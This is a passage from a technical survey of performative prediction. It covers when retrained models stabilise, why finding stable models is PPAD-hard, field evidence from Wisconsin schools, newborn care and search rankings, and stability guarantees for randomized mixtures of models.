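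The missing optimum is less harmful than the missing stable forecast in the cutoff example, because the company can get as close to zero loss as it likes. The burglary example has no stable forecast either, but a forecast of 0.1% is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Retraining from there, or rounding the forecast down to 0, would be a serious mistake, because the best fit to a year without burglaries is exactly 0, and deploying that forecast removes the guard.

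### From existence to computation

For one number, the existence proof came with a search method. Kakutani's theorem comes with nothing comparable, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that this is not an oversight. Take any Lipschitz function g that maps the allowed range of models into itself. Suppose that deploying θ produces the data point z = g(θ), and that the loss is

½‖θ − z‖².

The best fit to a single data point z is z itself. One round of retraining therefore turns θ into g(θ), and the stable models are exactly the fixed points of g. For this loss, β and γ both equal 1, so the feedback strength ρ equals the sensitivity L. Adding noise to the data makes no difference as long as their average is still g(θ). A method that found stable models in general would also find the fixed points of every Lipschitz function, and many hard problems can be stated as finding such a fixed point.

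The relevant measure of difficulty is a class of problems called PPAD, whose standard problem is End-of-a-Line. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) defines this problem with two small circuits. Every string of m bits is a point. One circuit computes a point's successor and the other its predecessor, so the points form lines that never branch. The all-zeros string begins a line, and the task is to find a point where some line ends or another begins. Such a point must exist, because a line through finitely many points can't go on forever without repeating itself. But with m = 100 there are about 10³⁰ points, and no known method is always much faster than following the line.

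Approximate fixed points have the same structure. Suppose we cut a triangle into many small triangles and give each corner one of three colors according to the direction in which g moves it. If a small triangle has all three colors, g moves its corners in conflicting directions. Because g is continuous and the corners are close together, it can't move any of them very far, so the triangle contains an approximate fixed point. To find such a triangle, we enter from outside through an edge with one red end and one blue end, and keep crossing red-blue edges. A small triangle has at most two such edges, so the path never branches. If the outer boundary has only one red-blue edge, the path has to stop in a three-colored triangle.

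A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Computer scientists use PPAD-hardness here instead of the better-known NP-hardness because a solution always exists, and the task is only to find one.

### The change at ρ = 1

To show that the hardness begins just above ρ = 1, Anagnostides and colleagues dilute the function. If T is a function whose fixed points are hard to find, let the response be

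g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

with a small λ. The fixed points of g are the same as those of T, but g is only slightly steeper than the function that returns θ unchanged. If T has Lipschitz constant K, then ρ is at most 1 + λK. The cost of diluting is that g moves each model only λ times as far as T does, so the search must be correspondingly more precise.

In these problems the data nearly agree with whatever model the deployer chooses, and a small disagreement carries all the difficulty. A deployer who can tolerate that disagreement can deploy anything. For one who can't, the position depends on ρ and on the stability gap ε, the most that any fixed alternative could save on the data produced:

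| Feedback strength | Finding a model with stability gap ε |
|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining works, but needs more and more rounds as ρ approaches 1 |
| ρ = 1 | Retraining can fail, but another method takes time polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/ε) |
| ρ up to 1 plus a multiple of ε⁴ | A version of that other method still works |
| ρ up to 1 plus a small multiple of ε | A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas takes time polynomial in 1/ε |
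| ρ as low as 1 + 68ε | PPAD-hard |

The last two rows differ only in the coefficient of ε, so neither bound can improve much unless PPAD turns out to be easy. For a gap of 0.001, the hard problems begin at about ρ = 1.07.

The method for ρ = 1 resembles bisection in many dimensions. When ρ is at most 1, a round of retraining never takes a model further from a stable one. If retraining turns θ into G(θ), every stable model is therefore at least as close to G(θ) as to θ. The searcher can draw a plane through θ, perpendicular to the line toward G(θ), and discard the side away from G(θ). Repeated cuts shrink the remaining region quickly. With the response y = −θ, for example, retraining jumps between θ and −θ forever, but each cut discards the side away from 0. Once ρ exceeds 1, a round of retraining can lead away from a stable model, so a cut may discard the stable model.

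Adding curvature to the loss brings ρ back below 1, but it may make the stable model inaccurate. In the earlier example y = 1 + 2θ, the stable model θ = −1 predicts the outcome exactly. If we add θ² to the loss ½(θ − y)², each best fit becomes a third of the outcome. Retraining now converges to a stable model at θ = 1, where the outcome is 3, so the prediction is off by 2.

### A hard case with a linear response

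The hardness survives even when g is affine, meaning linear up to a constant shift. Earlier work had shown that the following problem is PPAD-hard for some matrices A with small entries and vectors b: find a point θ\* in the cube [0, 1]ᵈ such that, for every θ in the cube,

(θ − θ\*) · (Aθ\* + b) ≥ −ε′, where ε′ ≈ 0.0147.

Anagnostides and colleagues set g(θ) = θ − (ε/ε′)(Aθ + b). A model θ\* with stability gap ε in their first-order sense satisfies (θ − θ\*) · (θ\* − g(θ\*)) ≥ −ε for every θ. Since θ\* − g(θ\*) equals (ε/ε′)(Aθ\* + b), multiplying both sides by ε′/ε gives (θ − θ\*) · (Aθ\* + b) ≥ −ε′, which is the hard problem. The steepness of g is at most 1 + ε/ε′, which gives the figure of 68ε.

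This linear problem is difficult because the stable model may lie on the boundary of the cube. Each of its parameters may be 0, 1, or somewhere between, and only in the last case does the parameter's equation have to hold. With 50 parameters, there are 3⁵⁰ combinations of these cases, more than 10²³. If the stable model is known to lie inside the cube, it is enough to solve one linear system, which computers do every day even for huge systems.

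Even a deployer with enough data to determine g completely still faces a PPAD-hard computation. If the deployer knows that the response is affine, d + 1 well-chosen deployments are enough to determine g, where d is the number of parameters.

These are worst-case results, and a real lender's problem may have structure that makes it easier. In the standard model of strategic classification, where applicants alter their features to get a favorable decision, nobody knows whether stable classifiers are hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect they may be easier to find in that model. They prove hardness only for a variant in which the classifier also sets the cost of altering features, as a regulator does with audits and penalties.

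Finding an optimal prediction instead of a stable one can also be hard. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding the best strategic classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it can be hard even to find a classifier that changing any single label would not improve. That problem is at least as hard as any in PLS, a class of problems in which searching by small improvements may take an enormous number of steps.

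With only two parameters, the hardness proof requires precision exponentially fine in the problem size, but a deployer who needs two or three correct digits can search a grid.

### Is PPAD still hard?

A proof that a problem is PPAD-hard shows that it is at least as hard as every other problem in PPAD. Researchers conjecture that PPAD has no efficient algorithm, but this is unproven, and a similar well-known conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in 2026. It held that solving 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical constraints, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations in October, and Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler one followed a month later.

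Some results about equilibria make the same assumption about End-of-a-Line. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* calls this assumption "ETH for PPAD". Its strict form is false if the original hypothesis is false, because an End-of-a-Line problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem of proportional size. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) relies on a looser version that ignores logarithmic factors. The new 3-SAT algorithms may also refute that version, depending on how much time they save.

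The results on stable models need a much weaker assumption, that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far slower than any polynomial. PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P equals NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, but whether P equals NP is an open question. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, expects the answer to be no and does not expect to live to see a proof. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would leave open whether PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

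Better evidence comes from cryptography. The Tarski paper cites work showing that PPAD is hard if problems such as learning with errors, which involves recovering a secret from noisy linear equations, are hard. An efficient general method for finding stable models would therefore undermine assumptions that encryption depends on.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, has results on both sides of the question of how hard stable models are to find. It includes a "PCP theorem" for PPAD, the type of result that extends hardness from exact solutions to approximate ones. It also includes faster algorithms for stochastic games. Anagnostides and colleagues had shown that finding a stable model very precisely is at least as hard as solving such games when the distance between models is measured by, say, the largest change in any one parameter. This holds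 even if retraining always brings models closer together. The new algorithms run in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential, so the comparison with stochastic games is now weaker evidence of difficulty.

On balance, it is still reasonable in December 2026 to presume that PPAD is hard, though the failure of the exponential time hypothesis is a reason to be less confident of this than before.

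### Counting deployments

One of the lower bounds does not depend on any conjecture. Suppose the deployer knows only how steep the response can be, and can learn more only by deploying a model θ and seeing its best refit, G(θ). Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even if the deployer sees G(θ) without sampling error, finding an approximate fixed point of G can take a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds even for a fixed precision and a ρ only a little above 1.

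The proof combines the diluted response with a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that finding an approximate fixed point of a Lipschitz function can require exponentially many evaluations. A deployer who sees (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) can subtract the first term and divide by λ to recover T(θ), so each deployment gives the same information as one evaluation of T. Finding an approximately stable prediction can therefore require exponentially many deployments.

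Faster computers and better algorithms can't get around this bound, because it applies to the number of times the deployer has to try a model on the public and observe the response. A deployer can avoid the bound only by knowing more about the response, as in the affine case, or by accepting something other than a single stable model.

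## How abruptly people and institutions respond to predictions

The convergence theorem for retraining requires people to respond weakly to a model, and the existence theorem requires their response to have no jumps. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice" and cite field studies from education, medicine and online search. Some of these studies support the claim better than others.

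### From a score to a label

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools received a list of students marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The state set its cutoff at 78.5% with a margin of about three points on either side, so a score below about 75.5% meant red and a score above about 81.5% meant green. A drop from 75.6% to 75.4% moved a student from yellow to red, and the state recommended that schools attend to red students first.

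If that attention works, the response function jumps down at the cutoff. Suppose a student would graduate with probability 78% under a red label and 73% under a yellow one. Then no score is correct, because every score below the 75.5% cutoff is too low and every score above it is too high. But a score right next to the cutoff is off by only 2.5 points. In general, when a single downward jump leaves no correct forecast, some forecast is still within about half the jump of being correct. Half the jump was 50 points in the earlier example, where the outcome went from certain to impossible.

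The direction of the jump matters too. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. When a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. As in the earlier examples, only a jump that works against the forecast, as in the readmission case, can make every possible forecast incorrect.

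### The Wisconsin estimate

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, measured the jump with a regression-discontinuity design. Students just below and just above a cutoff are nearly alike except for their label, so a gap in graduation rates at the cutoff estimates the label's effect. The researchers took students within one percentage point of each cutoff, fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The method itself assumes that, with the label held fixed, the chance of graduating varies smoothly with the score.

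| Change of label | Effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no jump, but also with a jump of 11 points at the high-risk cutoff. The 75% confidence interval for the high-risk label excludes zero, running from 0.8 to 8.7 points. An earlier randomized trial of a warning system in 73 Midwestern schools, which Perdomo and colleagues review, found slightly less chronic absenteeism after a year and no effect on suspensions or low grades.

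Later citations omit this uncertainty. Farina and Perdomo describe the Wisconsin result as a discontinuous jump and write that students below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students above it. Across all students the opposite is true: about 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The statement can only hold for students close to the cutoff, where the estimated difference is 5 percentage points, give or take 7.

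One plausible reason for a small effect is that the label did not require anyone to act. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

Even if each student's outcome jumps at a cutoff, the data as a whole need not jump. When scores are spread out, a small change in the model carries only a few people across the cutoff, so Farina and Perdomo's claim that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on a cutoff is too strong. By a rough calculation from the number of Wisconsin students near each cutoff, raising every score by one percentage point would have moved about 940 students out of the high-risk group and about 1,370 from moderate to low risk. Given the estimated effects, about 75 fewer of the roughly 215,000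 students would have graduated on time.

That is a change of 0.035 percentage points in the graduation rate for a one-point change in the scores, or a sensitivity L of about 0.04. Using the top of both confidence intervals gives about 0.1. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the regression left out districts that rarely used the system. But if the model's only adjustable parameter is a number added to every score, and the loss is squared error, ρ equals L and retraining converges easily. The full jump reappears when many people share exactly the same score, or when a single forecast drives a single decision.

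But the published scores were inaccurate. About 80% of white students with a score of about 35% graduated on time. A label with a 5-point effect can't explain a 45-point error, so most of the error must have had another cause.

Wisconsin's timing also differs from the basic framework, in which repeated risk minimization fits each model only to data collected under the previous model. Graduation takes years to observe, so the state trained its 2020–21 model for eighth graders on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Because the first scores date from 2013–14, the training data mixed students who never had a score with students whom several older models had scored.

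### Newborns and search results

The evidence for a large jump is better in medicine. American guidelines recommend intensive care for all babies born under 1,500 grams. *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children* (Chyn, Gold and Hastings, 2019; journal version 2021) compares babies on either side of that line, using 2,726 Rhode Island births between 1,300 and 1,700 grams. Babies just under the line spent 3.4 more days in intensive care than babies just over it. They later scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on school tests and were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enroll in college.

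The direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size. Chyn and colleagues report that the estimates keep their sign and rough magnitude under other specifications but sometimes lose statistical significance. Earlier work with the same cutoff found smaller gains in test scores, of 0.13 standard deviations in Chile and 0.22 in Norway. Chyn and colleagues found no consistent pattern of jumps at other round weights, which makes it less likely that rounding by hospital staff produced the result.

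Birth weight, however, is a measurement, and hospitals don't change how they weigh babies based on the children's later test scores. The study shows that an institution can respond abruptly to a number and that the response can change lives, but it doesn't test whether a sequence of retrained models would stabilize. If a hospital replaced the weight cutoff with a cutoff on predicted risk, it might well face a jump of this size for each child, and the sensitivity of its data to changes in the model would again depend on how many children were near the cutoff.

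In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran a randomized experiment on online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly chose how to arrange the results of each query, for example by keeping the original order or swapping the top two. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 points, a loss of more than half its clicks. The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact percentages may not carry over to all users. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom.

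Because a ranking has no intermediate positions, a tiny change in the model can swap two pages with nearly equal relevance scores and move 19% of the clicks on that query. The swap tends to confirm the new forecast, because a page gets more clicks when it is ranked first. In every arrangement tested, the top result received the most clicks on average, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of the rankings were close to performatively stable. An engine retrained on its own clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever order it started with. When results were randomly swapped, however, Google's original first choice drew more clicks in the top spot than the other results did there.

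The experiment measures only the immediate response, since its analysis assumes that rearranging one page does not affect how the user responds to the next. That assumption has limits. An earlier experiment on Bing, which was part of the Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

### Accurate models that harm patients

The radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues involves a jump that favors the forecast. To illustrate with invented numbers, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment but only 20% without. The hospital used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

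| | Everyone treated | Model deployed | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Survival of all patients | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. After one round of retraining, the model is performatively stable, its forecasts are exactly right, and its loss is lower than before deployment, but ten more patients in every hundred die within six months.

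In simulations across a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, so the numbers in this example are not unusually extreme. A rising AUC is not always a bad sign, however. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and then began treating patients with a good prognosis, a rise would mean the treatment was helping them.

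A calibration check before retraining would have revealed the problem, because the model forecast 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But the same check could also flag a beneficial model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a setting with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it didn't change treatment for any group whose outcomes depend on it. A model that saves lives by changing treatment must therefore be miscalibrated either before or after deployment. They add that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, which can't distinguish beneficial models from harmful ones.

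*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In this example, that would keep the forecast for fast-growing tumours nearer to 40%. The hospital would still withhold treatment, because 40% is below its cutoff. The problem comes from the rule that connects forecasts to treatment, which retraining cannot change.

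### Models that learn from earlier models' output

A generative model can change its future training data more directly, by writing some of it. Suppose 60% of the product reviews people write are positive, and each model writes half of the reviews in the next training set. If a model learns that a share θ of reviews are positive and writes positive ones at that rate, the next training set is 30% + θ/2 positive. The sensitivity is 0.5, and retraining converges to the human rate of 60%.

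Now suppose that the model always writes whichever kind of review it has learned is more common. At θ = 60% it writes only positive reviews, so the next training set is 80% positive, and the positive share stays there. If θ had started below 50%, the model would have written only negative reviews, and the positive share would have settled at 30%. The distribution map now has a jump at θ = 50%, caused by how the model turns what it has learned into output, and there is a stable model on either side.

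Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied loops of this kind in image labeling and text generation and found that models are more stable when their outputs behave like samples from their training data. Farina and Perdomo, citing 2026 work by Moritz Hardt, also say that such feedback is widespread in language modeling.

When models sample faithfully, the share of model-written text in the data acts as the feedback strength ρ, so the earlier bound on accumulated fitting errors grows as that share rises. With no new human text, ρ is 1 and nothing reduces the errors. Old output also stays online, so a new model may learn from every model before it. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantees to this case.

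### Estimating the sensitivity before deployment

A deployer can work out β and γ in ρ = Lβ/γ in advance, because they depend on the loss and the range of the data. The sensitivity L depends on how people will react, which the deployer can learn from existing records only if the predictions or decisions have already varied.

If an institution already uses a cutoff, a regression-discontinuity study can estimate the jump there. The deployer can then run the new model on old records and count how many people score near the cutoff, as in the Wisconsin calculation. If no cutoff exists, a small experiment can stand in for deployment, as the browser extension did without access to Google's algorithm. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Such a trial shows whether one particular model helps patients,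 but because it compares that model with no model, it doesn't show how the data would change from one retrained model to the next.

All of these methods give only a lower bound on L, because L is the greatest change per unit over all pairs of models and they test only some pairs. The same is true of performative power, which *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines as the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause with a given set of actions. The paper uses an earlier study of search advertising to estimate that a firm's power is at least 0.0048 clicks per view. This is the gain from showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second, and it equals 21% of the second slot's usual click rate. An upper bound on either quantity requires an assumption about the effects of untested models or actions.

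Small trials also miss reactions that depend on scale. A newspaper could not estimate the chance of a bank run by showing its forecast to 1% of depositors, because each depositor's decision to withdraw depends on how many others have seen the forecast.

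## Randomizing among models

In the cutoff example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, so no forecast is stable. A forecaster can smooth out this jump by adding noise. Suppose the forecaster chooses a center θ and announces θ + U, where U is a random number spread evenly between −s and s. The outcome still depends on which side of 1/2 the announced number lands, but the chance of landing on each side now changes gradually with θ. For centers within s of 1/2, the chance of outcome 1 is

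1/2 − (θ − 1/2)/(2s),

which is a straight line with slope −1/(2s). At θ = 1/2 the chance is also 1/2, so the center matches the average outcome. This works for any s above 0. With s = 0.001, every announcement lies between 49.9% and 50.1%.

Retraining needs far more noise than that. If the forecaster refits the center to the observed share of 1s, each round multiplies a small distance from 1/2 by 1/(2s). With s = 0.1 the factor is 5, and a center of 0.45 becomes 0.75, then 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0. The distance shrinks only if s is greater than 1/2, which makes the noise wider than the scale from 0 to 1. At s = 0.75, a third of the announcements around a center of 1/2 would fall below 0 or above 1. The forecaster could round these to 0 or 1 without changing any outcome, but readers would learn very little from such a forecast.

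### Noise from the public

People's own mistakes can have the same smoothing effect. In the standard model of strategic classification, every applicant knows the lender's cutoff and raises their score exactly to it if the loan is worth the effort. Scores should then pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show it, because teachers adjusted scores to just above the passing mark, but the pattern disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. They also cite a field experiment in Kenya that paid participants if an app classified them as high earners. Participants who knew the app's formula tended to change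 their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

In their alternative model, each applicant aims at a slightly wrong cutoff, θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Moving the true cutoff by one unit then shifts at most 1/(2σ) of the probability from some scores to others. This bound has the same form as the slope in the calculation above. With this noise, there is always a cutoff that is stable in the weaker, first-order sense. If applicants instead aim perfectly but a random share of them, however small, never change their scores, no cutoff is stable even in that sense, and retraining oscillates between two cutoffs.

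But a lender can't choose σ, and the response gets steeper as applicants learn to hit the cutoff more precisely. Even with a well-behaved loss, retraining is guaranteed to converge only if there is enough noise to bring ρ below 1.

### The stability gap of a mixture

Adding noise to a forecast is one way of randomizing among models. More generally, let μ be a mixture, meaning a probability distribution over models. The deployer draws a model θ from μ, deploys it, and collects data from D(θ). The stability gap of the mixture is

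Gap(μ) = max over θ′ of E[Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))],

where E is the average over draws of θ from μ. The first term is the loss that the deployer suffers. The second is the loss that a fixed alternative θ′ would have had on the same data. A mixture is stable if its gap is zero or less, and ε-stable if its gap is at most ε. When μ always picks the same model, this is the earlier definition of a stable model.

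In the cutoff example, with squared error, the gaps are easy to compute:

| What the forecaster announces | Average loss | Loss of the best fixed alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 or 1/2 + δ, equally often | 1/4 + δ/2 + δ²/2 | 1/4 | δ/2 + δ²/2 |
| 1/2 plus noise of half-width s | 1/4 + s/2 + s²/3 | 1/4 | s/2 + s²/3 |

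In the third row, announcing 1/2 produces a 1, for a loss of 1/4, and announcing 1/2 + δ produces a 0, for a loss of (1/2 + δ)². Half the outcomes are 1s, so the best fixed alternative is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. At δ = 0.01, the average loss from the two announcements is about 0.005 higher than that.

Randomizing does not always help. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, which over time produces an even mix of the two. This mix has three times the gap of announcing 1/2, because each of its forecasts is as wrong as possible. The weights also matter. If the forecaster announces 1/2 on 60% of occasions and a number barely above it on the rest, 60% of the outcomes are 1s. A fixed forecast of 0.6 would then do better, so the gap stays near 0.01 however small δ is.

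The gap can also be negative. If the outcome always equals the forecast, a forecaster who announces 0 or 1 with equal probability has zero loss. Any fixed alternative has a loss of at least 1/4 on those outcomes, because half of them are 0s and half are 1s. A mixture can do better than every fixed model because each model drawn from it is evaluated on the data that model produced.

### Why nearly stable mixtures exist

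Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture with a gap as small as one likes exists for any distribution map. They assume that the range of models is convex and compact and that the loss is continuous and convex in the model. The proof treats the problem as a game between the deployer, who picks a mixture μ, and a critic, who picks an alternative θ′ and wins

Φ(μ, θ′) = E[Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))].

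The most that the critic can win against μ is the stability gap of μ. The proof then goes as follows:

1. For a fixed alternative θ′, Φ is linear in the weights of the mixture. Each model θ contributes a certain number, and Φ is the weighted average of those numbers.
2. For a fixed mixture, Φ is continuous and concave in θ′ (a concave function is a convex one turned upside down). The data do not depend on θ′, so the critic's loss is an average of convex functions, which is convex, and Φ subtracts it.
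3. These are the conditions of Sion's minimax theorem. It follows that the deployer can do as well when moving first as when moving second, or at least come as close to that as desired.
4. Suppose that the critic moves first and names θ′. The deployer can reply by deploying θ′ itself. Then Φ = Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) = 0, so the critic wins nothing.
5. By step 3, the deployer can therefore also move first and hold the critic's winnings below any positive number α. The mixture that does this has a gap below α.

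The proof does not require D to be continuous because it never relies on nearby models producing similar data. Only the mixture's weights change, and shifting 1% of the weight from one model to another changes Φ by a small amount even if the two models produce completely different data. In step 4, the deployer copies the critic's model exactly, so the two losses cancel whatever the data are.

In the cutoff example, a forecaster who must announce a single number first always loses at least 1/4, because the critic sees which outcome that number produces and names that outcome. Randomizing removes this advantage, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The deployer can't get the right mixture from the proof, but can find one with no-regret algorithms or newer cutting-plane methods.

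### Limits of the existence result

The guarantee is for gaps as close to zero as desired, and a gap of exactly zero may be impossible. Farina and Perdomo show this with models between −1 and 1. Deploying θ produces the outcome z = −1 if θ is negative and z = 1 otherwise, and the loss of model θ′ is 1 + zθ′. The deployed model then has a loss of 1 + |θ|, and the critic does best by choosing −1 or 1, whichever has the opposite sign to the average outcome. The gap is

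E|θ| + |E z|.

This is zero only if θ is 0 on every draw, but then z would always be 1 and the gap would be 1. An even mix of −a and a has a gap of a, which the deployer can make arbitrarily small but not zero. As a shrinks, the two models approach the single model 0, which lacks the balance between outcomes that keeps the mixture's gap small. The cutoff example has the same problem, since a gap of zero there would require announcing 1/2 every time.

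A deployer who can tolerate a gap of 0.001 can ignore this. A loss that isn't convex causes more serious trouble. Suppose models range from 0 to 1, deploying θ produces the outcome z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which rewards being far from the outcome. Every deployed model matches its outcome, so every mixture has an average loss of 1. The critic saves E[θ²] by choosing 0 and E[(1 − θ)²] by choosing 1. Because θ² + (1 − θ)² is always at least 1/2, the larger of these savings is at least 1/4, and so is the gap.

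The deployer does best by deploying 1/2 every time, which leaves a gap of exactly 1/4, so randomizing gains nothing. The response is as smooth as it could be, since the outcome equals the model. The proof fails at its second step because Φ is no longer concave in θ′. Like the earlier existence theorem, this one therefore does not directly cover neural networks.

### Reacting to the draw or to the mixture

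The proof assumes that when the deployer draws θ, the data come from D(θ), as if θ were the only model in use. Farina and Perdomo justify this for the Wisconsin schools by arguing that students respond to the specific prediction made about them, not to the mixture of models it came from. This is plausible where a school sees only a colored label and acts on it.

The assumption that people respond only to the forecast they see is less plausible when they affect one another, as depositors do in a bank run. If a newspaper printed a different forecast in each copy, depositors would react to the whole mixture, so the newspaper would have to draw one forecast at random and print it in every copy. Even then, depositors who knew about the draw might react to its odds instead of the printed forecast.

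A reader who reacts to the mixture can undo the benefit of randomizing. Suppose the reader in the cutoff example knows the forecaster's odds, makes the event happen if the average forecast is at most 1/2, and prevents it otherwise. If the average is at most 1/2, the outcome is 1 and the average squared error is at least 1/4, while a fixed forecast of 1 would have had no error. The same reasoning applies if the average is above 1/2. Every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4, so none does better than always announcing 1/2.

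Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose environment reacts in this way to the probabilities of their actions. In one example, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know that day's choice, but they know the car's reputation, and they cut it off more often if it is usually careful. Comparing careful days with aggressive days would miss this effect because the car's reputation is the same on both.

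They prove that, if the response is continuous in the odds, some policy uses only actions that are best given that policy. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does the existence proof for a single stable model. If the response jumps, there may be no such policy. This result implies that a deployer with a finite list of models has a stable mixture if each model's loss varies continuously with the mixture's weights.

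When people react to the mixture instead of the drawn model, the existence of a stable mixture depends on a continuous response. It no longer depends on a convex loss, because the average loss of a mixture is linear in its weights for any loss. Take the loss 1 − (z − θ)² again, but let the outcome equal the average of the mixture instead of the drawn model. An even mix of 0 and 1 produces the outcome 1/2 and has a loss of 3/4. No fixed model does better, since none is further from 1/2 than 0 and 1 are. The mixture is therefore exactly stable, whereas no mixture came close when the outcome followed the draw.

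There is some reason to expect the response to be continuous. Bell and colleagues note that even if others cannot see the exact probabilities behind a random choice, they can estimate them from past choices, and their response then depends continuously on those probabilities. Suppose that a forecaster announces 49% or 51% at random, and the reader makes the event happen unless most of the last n forecasts were 51%. If n is odd and both forecasts are equally likely, the event has a 50% chance. Raising the probability of announcing 51% from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the chance of the event by one percentage point for n = 1 and by about eight points for n = 101. The response stays continuous but gets steeper as the reader sees more forecasts, as it did when the noise shrank.

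### Whether to reveal the draw

A deployer can influence which reaction occurs by choosing when to make the draw public. Suppose a lender has ten possible rules, each requiring a different certificate. Qualified applicants start with no certificate and can earn any one of the ten. Unqualified applicants each have one already and can't earn another. If the lender draws a rule at random and announces it before people apply, qualified applicants earn the right certificate and are all accepted, while each unqualified applicant has a 10% chance. If it draws the rule only after people apply, qualified applicants have to guess, and the lender rejects 90% of them.

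This example is adapted from *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023). The paper compares a learner's mistakes with those the best fixed rule would have made, given how applicants would have responded to that rule. The stability gap instead holds the data fixed. When applicants respond to the odds, the learner can be forced to make about Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, where Δ is the largest number of alternative profiles open to any applicant (ten in the example). When applicants respond to the rule actually drawn, the learner's excess mistakes per applicant approach zero over time.

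*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves the second result. The learner's excess mistakes grow with the square root of the number of applicants, which is the best possible rate even when applicants don't respond. With 100 times as many applicants, the excess per applicant falls by a factor of ten. However, the learner must know which changes applicants can make, and must sometimes use rules outside the list it is measured against.

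Announcing which classifier was drawn may not be enough if people have to prepare in advance. An applicant who needs a year to earn a certificate can't wait to see this month's classifier before starting. People who can't see the current classifier may go by their experience with past ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models such people as responding to a weighted average of past classifiers, with less weight on older ones. People with short memories respond only to the latest classifier, while those with long memories respond to roughly the average of all of them. If a lender redraws its classifier every week from the same mixture, that average approaches the mixture.

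When data depend on past models, Farina and Perdomo prove a different kind of guarantee. No fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss over the whole period, on the same data, than the sequence of models the deployer actually used. But this doesn't give the deployer a mixture of models to keep drawing from, because the same models in a different order could produce different data.

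### What one person gets

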